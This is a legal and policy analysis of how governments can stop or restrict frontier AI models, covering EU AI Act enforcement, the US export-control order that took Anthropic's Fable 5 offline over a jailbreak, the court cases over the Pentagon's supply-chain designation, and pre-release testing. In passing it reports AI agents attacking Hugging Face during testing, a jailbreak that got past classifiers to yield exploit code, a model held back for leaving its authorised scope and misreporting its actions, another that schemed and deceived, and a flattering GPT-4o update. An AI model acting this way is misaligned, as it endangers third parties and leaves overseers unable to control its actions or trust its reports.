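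This is slow for a power meant to deal with serious dangers. The Commission was still reading answers more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, whereas California's DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision. The Commission had less reason to hurry, partly because the test that led to the attack had ended, while Cruise's cars were still on the road. The companies were also cooperating to some extent.

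Limited capacity is a more lasting problem. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to take every available step, including removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their models. The second request matters more because, without its own tests, the Commission would depend on the developer for evidence, much as California's attorney general does.

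Politics may also discourage the Commission from using its strongest power, withdrawing a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July. Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. The article also says the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, when the Commission could not yet compel the company to provide it.

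### Models still in testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt that it does.

The Commission can reasonably point out that a developer with models on the EU market must keep assessing and reducing their systemic risks, and that the Act's preamble refers to measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is much stronger if the agents ran on a version of a model that Europeans can already use, because the exemption seems to cover an experimental model that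 OpenAI never released.

Withdrawal would not help in that case anyway. The Commission could demand better testing conditions before the model's release in the EU, but the tests might take place in California and the developer might not plan to release the model at all.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini. Until then, the Commission would also find it difficult to show that a developer of one of these models had broken the rules.

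### National powers over AI systems

National authorities can act more forcefully against an AI system, such as a chatbot or a medical device that contains a model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the European Commission's *Article 79* explains, the authority itself takes provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system. The Market Surveillance Regulation also provides for authorities to require restrictions on access to a website when no other means would be effective against a serious risk, a power the Italian privacy regulator did not have against DeepSeek.

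Companies that sell a chatbot built on their own model may have to answer to the AI Office instead. According to a Commission press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the office enforces the rules on transparency and prohibited practices for such products, including ChatGPT. The Act as passed in 2024 gave the office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over them. If the office can use all those powers, the Commission may find it easier to block ChatGPT as a product than to withdraw the model inside it. The Commission would first have to show that the chatbot broke a rule for AI systems, and most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later.

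## The US export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off all users in less than five hours. Lutnick used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology away from hostile countries, and he did not need a judge's approval. He withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

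### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

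Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*.

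Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models to any "foreign person", which in export law means almost anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. The requirement applied inside the United States as well as abroad, so it covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and a wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Both models were offline worldwide by about 10 p.m.

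Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If so, the order was a ban on deployment to everyone, including Americans, written as a restriction on foreigners.

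### Two accounts of the warning and the evidence

The White House and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had and how serious the jailbreak was. Most of the details come from anonymous officials and people close to the company, mainly in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Cai and Haslett's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026).

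| | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic assured officials that the model was safe | Anthropic told the government about the release several times, and nobody objected |
| Warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily | Officials called at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Evidence | The National Security Agency (NSA) looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" | Officials described the evidence only verbally, and Lutnick's letter gave no specifics |
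| Seriousness | The jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It allowed routine defensive work that other models could also do |
| Amodei's response | He refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | He explained why the finding was minor |

Both sides agree that Amodei spoke to senior officials before the letter arrived and argued that the jailbreak was narrow. A White House official said he took part in three calls. The two sides mainly disagree about whether officials told him enough about their concerns for him to answer them.

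Anthropic has published much more evidence about the jailbreak itself. It tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

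These tests are good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have, but they do not show that nobody could extend it. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, so an official might reasonably treat a small flaw in them as a sign of larger ones. But the government has not published evidence of a larger flaw. According to news reports, officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

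### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. One problem was that officials had described different conditions for lifting the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, another official told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic had no control over the second condition.

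Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. A US official said the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found the first changes inadequate and asked for more. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is how they saw the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline for so long.

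On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but limiting access to known users is often more reliable than a filter that anyone on the internet can try to beat.

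Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Baran (2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models.

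These terms resemble a settlement. Lutnick obtained promises about future models that Congress had never required of any developer, and Anthropic had a strong reason to agree quickly because it was preparing to go public.

### What an is-informed letter is

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes rules listing the goods, software and technology that companies need a licence to export. BIS can also impose a requirement without publishing a rule, by sending an "is-informed" letter that privately tells one company it now needs a licence for a particular item, customer or use. The requirement applies immediately. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Anthropic's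 letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The first of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That standard suits a dangerous model fairly well, since it does not require harm to be likely, but the regulation is much less suitable for a worldwide ban. The risk that Fable 5 would help Chinese intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a British hospital, unless nobody can stop Chinese users from posing as British ones.

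The other ground was section 4817 of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The section provides for several departments to identify these technologies together, with public comment. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter together and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic could have argued that Lutnick skipped the step that would have made the technology eligible for control, though he could have replied that interim controls are for cases that cannot wait.

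Kessler also denied that BIS had acted because of a phone call. He said it had acted on "our evaluation of the risks", but when a representative asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a licence, but negotiation was the only practical option. BIS normally has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and a newer model might have replaced Fable 5 by then. The licensing system was also built for individual shipments, so it would have been hard to apply to a chatbot with millions of users.

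### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Sending a model's weights abroad would be the clearest example of exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, because the person might take the knowledge home. But people who used Fable 5 never received its weights; they sent questions to computers Anthropic controlled and got answers back.

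BIS had long treated this kind of remote use as a service rather than an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that software companies have relied on. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

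Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is based on distillation. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions, so access may gradually give away some of the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished program, but BIS does not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. The possibility of distillation therefore seems a weak reason to treat every chatbot conversation as a deemed export.

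In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that some of a model's answers might count as technology, which export law defines as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, for example, Anthropic might be exporting that explanation. This theory is more convincing because it concerns the actual danger, but it covers only the dangerous answers. To ban all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

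Remote use of a model probably was not an export under the rules in force in June 2026. A control on the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees and left Fable 5 available to the public. It might also have prevented some of the engineers who could fix the jailbreak from working on it.

### Why a court might not have intervened

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A judge can then examine whether the agency followed the right procedure, considered the evidence and explained its decision. Section 4821 of the export-control statute exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's provisions on judicial review and its requirements for public comment and formal hearings.

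A company's only remaining arguments are that the order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted ultra vires, meaning beyond the power Congress gave it. Ultra vires claims are very hard to win. In *Federal Express Corp. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx complained that BIS was punishing it for carrying illegal exports it did not know about. The federal appeals court in Washington required FedEx to show that the agency had plainly violated a clear statutory limit, and FedEx lost.

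A judge could therefore have preferred Anthropic's reading of "export" and still let the order stand, because the statute did not clearly rule out the government's reading. The judge would not have decided whether the evidence about the jailbreak was sound, which was the most important question for safety.

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June, it asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export-control statute, and also cited Congress's protection for "informational materials" in sanctions law.

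Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case as moot once the challenged order is withdrawn. Legion could argue that its case was not moot because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a judge might want evidence that he was likely to do so. An official can therefore use a short-lived order to put heavy pressure on a developer and withdraw it before a judge decides whether it was legal.

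Anthropic could also have challenged the order on free-speech grounds. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding. Lutnick's letter had much the same faults, but Anthropic would first have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5's answers were speech.

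### The order under the *Mathews* factors

Anthropic could also have claimed a due process violation. Courts decide such claims by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest.

Anthropic's interest was substantial because it lost the income from its best models for 18 days with no prospect of compensation, although it could still sell its older ones. The government would have cited *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a dispute over imported tea in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That ruling helps the government with Anthropic's customers abroad, but it is much less persuasive for American customers, whom Lutnick apparently also wanted to cut off.

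The risk of a mistake was high because officials had to decide within about a day what a new jailbreak meant, and experts disagreed. A little more procedure would have helped. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the same vulnerabilities. If officials had waited until the next day for those results, they might have reached a different decision or explained why the results did not reassure them.

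The government's interest in speed was also strong if it honestly believed that attackers could use the jailbreak immediately. Its interest in secrecy was weaker. Officials had good reason not to publish the jailbreak, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about it. The Department of War had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance for its facilities before their dispute, so officials could probably have shown the company classified evidence too.

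The three phone calls might count as a hearing. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a school could suspend a pupil for up to ten days after an informal conversation in which it explained the accusation and the evidence and listened to the pupil's reply. The calls came close to this if officials described Amazon's findings to Amodei, but not if they mentioned only a "national security threat", as an Anthropic source told Axios.

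Anthropic has a better precedent in a national security case, *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The appeals court in Washington accepted that the government could keep classified evidence secret, but held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before losing its property.

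A court would probably have tolerated an emergency order lasting a few days. The order Anthropic received was more vulnerable because it had no end date and guaranteed no hearing afterwards. The racing trainer in *Barry v. Barchi* won because he was not guaranteed such a hearing, even though his suspension was for only 15 days. Anthropic met officials many times in June, but those officials belonged to the administration that had issued the order, and nobody independent was there to decide who was right.

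### A fast order without a standard

There are serious arguments for the order. The warning came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, and the NSA had looked at the findings. Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, then removed the model worldwide the day after Jassy's call. The European Commission could not have done this, because its powers stop at the EU's borders. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, 18 days without Fable 5 would have been a small loss compared with a major cyberattack. The order was also reversible, so even if the jailbreak was harmless, Anthropic and its customers suffered a real loss but recovered their access.

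However, this defence would justify almost any precaution unless someone specifies how much evidence is enough. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at one point insisted on guardrails that users could not bypass. If that was the standard, no developer could have met it, because none knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

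The government did not restrict other models that could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that those models were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. That answer is coherent, because what a model can do without its safeguards matters more than one leaked result. But officials had not published the capability threshold before applying it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, warned that future governments could use the same tool against any company they disliked.

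The secrecy may also discourage people from reporting problems. A tester may hesitate to tell the government about a small flaw if the report could lead to a worldwide shutdown, and a competitor may be tempted to exaggerate a flaw. Officials can reduce both risks by having an independent laboratory check each report before they act, or within a few days of acting if the danger is urgent.

In a statement that night, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay earlier that month. As Rozenshtein describes the proposal, the government could block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. In its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic had mostly preferred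 deterrence to enforcement before harm occurred.

By 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had begun drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four points:

1. how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
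4. how easily other people can find or obtain the method.

Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were right. A published scale like this would give both sides something specific to argue about, and officials could use it to explain why one model had to go offline and another did not. But the companies that sell the models are writing it, and it does not set a score that should lead to a stop order. Congress or an agency would have to set that score.

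The government continued to rely on less formal pressure. President Trump's June executive order had set up only a voluntary system for testing models before release, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

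No court reviewed the June order, but two courts have reviewed the Department of War's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude, and the department did not find that offering Claude to the public was dangerous. It was Anthropic that argued Claude was not safe enough for some uses. The rulings are still the best available evidence of how judges treat a national security claim against an AI developer.

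Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without those restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

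Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal trial court in California heard the challenge to the designation under a military procurement law, and the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went directly to the appeals court in Washington.

### The California ruling on retaliation

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to due process and had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

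Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, then compared the government's explanation with its behaviour. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

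The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and told the company the two sides were "very close". Lin thought officials who truly feared sabotage would not have behaved this way. She left the department free to choose another AI supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for criticising it.

Lin also found that Hegseth had violated the procurement law and that the designation was arbitrary. She could rule on whether it was arbitrary because the APA applied. A judge would have no such power under export-control law, so a challenge to the June order would have had to argue that it violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded legal authority.

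### The appeals court's deference

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

On 25 September, the same court upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a national security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

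The two rulings concern different statutes, so they do not formally contradict each other, but the judges viewed similar facts very differently. Lin asked whether the government's stated fear was the real reason for its action, whereas the majority in Washington was satisfied that the record supported the government's conclusion about the risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also complained that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, while the request was pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's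 Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What a retaliation claim over Fable 5 would have needed

Some people suspected that the June order was also a punishment. Hegseth gave them a reason when he publicly celebrated the order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that the two were unrelated.

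On the public evidence, Anthropic would have found retaliation harder to prove in June than in February. Amazon's warning gave officials a new reason to act, unrelated to Anthropic's opinions. They also lifted the order once the company had changed its safeguards and made its commitments, which is roughly what people worried about a jailbreak would do. The best evidence of retaliation was that officials acted against only one developer, without a published standard. A written threshold would therefore have protected the government as well as Anthropic, because officials could have shown that they would treat any other company the same way.

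Judges may also defer less to a stop order than to the Pentagon's designation. The appeals court was reluctant to tell the military which software to buy during a war. The government has much more freedom to choose what it buys than to forbid a company to sell to everyone else, so a developer could fairly argue that the September ruling does not apply to an order like Lutnick's.

The 2018 supply-chain law has a procedure that would be useful for such orders. An agency must usually notify a company and consider its response before excluding it. In urgent national security cases, the agency can act first, but must then give notice and consider the response as soon as practicable. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could still have taken Fable 5 offline on the evening of 12 June, and Anthropic would have had a legal right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it within days.

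## Government testing without the power to block

Ten days before Lutnick's order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Taking part is voluntary, and Trump's order gives nobody a new power to block a model if the results are bad. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on similar terms. After a worrying result, the developer can hold the model back, agree to an official request to limit it, or release it anyway.

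### The executive order of 2 June

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a system with three parts:

1. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
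3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. It is also a maximum, so a developer could give the testers two days and still follow the order. Just Security notes that an earlier draft, which Trump withdrew hours before a signing ceremony in May, allowed 90 days.

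The benchmark measures only hacking, so the system would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

The order offers access to "the Federal Government" without naming the agency that will examine the model. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the system, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department. Yet Commerce's testing body, CAISI, already tests models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it do so since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026.

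The order does not specify what happens after a bad test result. Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Trump could not have created such a requirement alone. Just Security argued that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

The administration's later actions, including its use of export controls against Anthropic, probably did not legally contradict section 3(c), although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Section 5 also denies developers any right they could enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the promise that testing was voluntary.

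Officials finished the detailed framework around the end of July but did not publish it. They told executives that it covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Exempting US models with published weights is hard to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a later test shows the model is dangerous.

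The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and for records showing its legal basis. On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in 2023 as a research body inside a government department, not as a regulator. Developers decide whether to give it access, and it cannot delay a release or attach conditions to one. CEPA, a think tank, reports that both the US and the UK reviewed Fable 5 before Anthropic released it.

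The institute's access may also depend on US policy. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to American models without any change in British law.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One concerned staying within its authorised scope, and the other reporting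 the actions it had taken.

This is the fastest way to stop a model, because no outsider had to prove anything to a judge. It is also the least secure, because OpenAI set the standard and could have lowered it. OpenAI also had outside reasons for caution, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and California was already investigating.

The federal tests might well have missed the problem, since a benchmark of hacking ability does not measure whether a model is honest about its work.

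Advice from outside testers can also lead a developer to hold a model back. In 2025, Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack, so it did not reach the company's threshold for critical cyber risk.

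Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

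OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout. On 26 June, it gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that the company sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

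The request therefore had much the same effect as a stop order for 12 days. If officials had a real concern about hacking, the extra time to test was worth the short delay. But they published no finding, so outsiders cannot tell what worried them or whether the extra testing resolved it.

Conner's article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, argued in August that no single step creates a licence, but that officials in effect license a model by deciding what standards it must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating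 access to frontier AI models* (2026).

"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for the government to agree. But OpenAI had none of the protections that come with a California driverless-car permit. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the government's process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

### Releasing a model despite a warning

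There appears to be no documented case of a developer releasing a model after US or UK government testers advised against it. One reason is that these testers usually report what a model can do and leave the decision to the developer. Another is that a developer could now ignore a warning without the public knowing, because the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

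In the closest government example, CAISI tested DeepSeek models that were already public, and DeepSeek left them available after CAISI published its results. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

In April 2025, OpenAI overrode a milder warning from its own testers, some of whom felt that an update to its GPT-4o model behaved slightly oddly. The company's measurements looked good, so it released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

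### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten the company in order to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book, but its letters mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the letters.

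The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, the agency that will administer the RAISE Act. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. A plaintiff must show that a reasonable person would, in context, understand the official's conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

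The Court discussed four factors that help a judge decide. The table applies them to GPT-5.6.

| Factor | What is known about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The official's words and tone | OpenAI and the press describe a request, but the exact words are not public |
| The official's power over the company | Lutnick, who discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the launch, had just used export controls against Anthropic |
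| How the company understood the request | OpenAI called its agreement a "short-term step" towards a wider release |
| Any mention of punishment | None reported |

On this evidence, OpenAI would probably struggle to prove coercion. Its best argument is the timing, since any developer would have had Anthropic's experience in mind. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought bypassing the government's review was risky. But Axios's source said OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, which suggests it might have agreed anyway.

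OpenAI would also have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, but they seem to have been worried about hacking. No higher court has settled whether a model's output is speech. The claim would be much stronger if, before a model's release, an official demanded that it stop criticising the president. A developer could then quote the White House's statement, reported by King & Spalding, that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

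### A request leaves nothing to appeal

A company that receives a government order can ask a court to annul it, but a request is harder to challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can normally review only final agency actions, which complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. A request that the company is free to refuse has no legal consequences. If the company agrees to it, the government can also argue that the company made the decision itself.

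Customers are in an even weaker position. Legion LegalTech could sue over Fable 5 because Lutnick had signed an order that a judge could annul. A business that could not get GPT-5.6 in June would have had to show that the government, not OpenAI, had denied it access. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a similar claim from social media users because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause the removal of their posts.

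The administration can therefore get a developer to agree voluntarily to something that a court might not let it order. The developer has little reason to object, because it will need the same officials' goodwill when it releases its next model.

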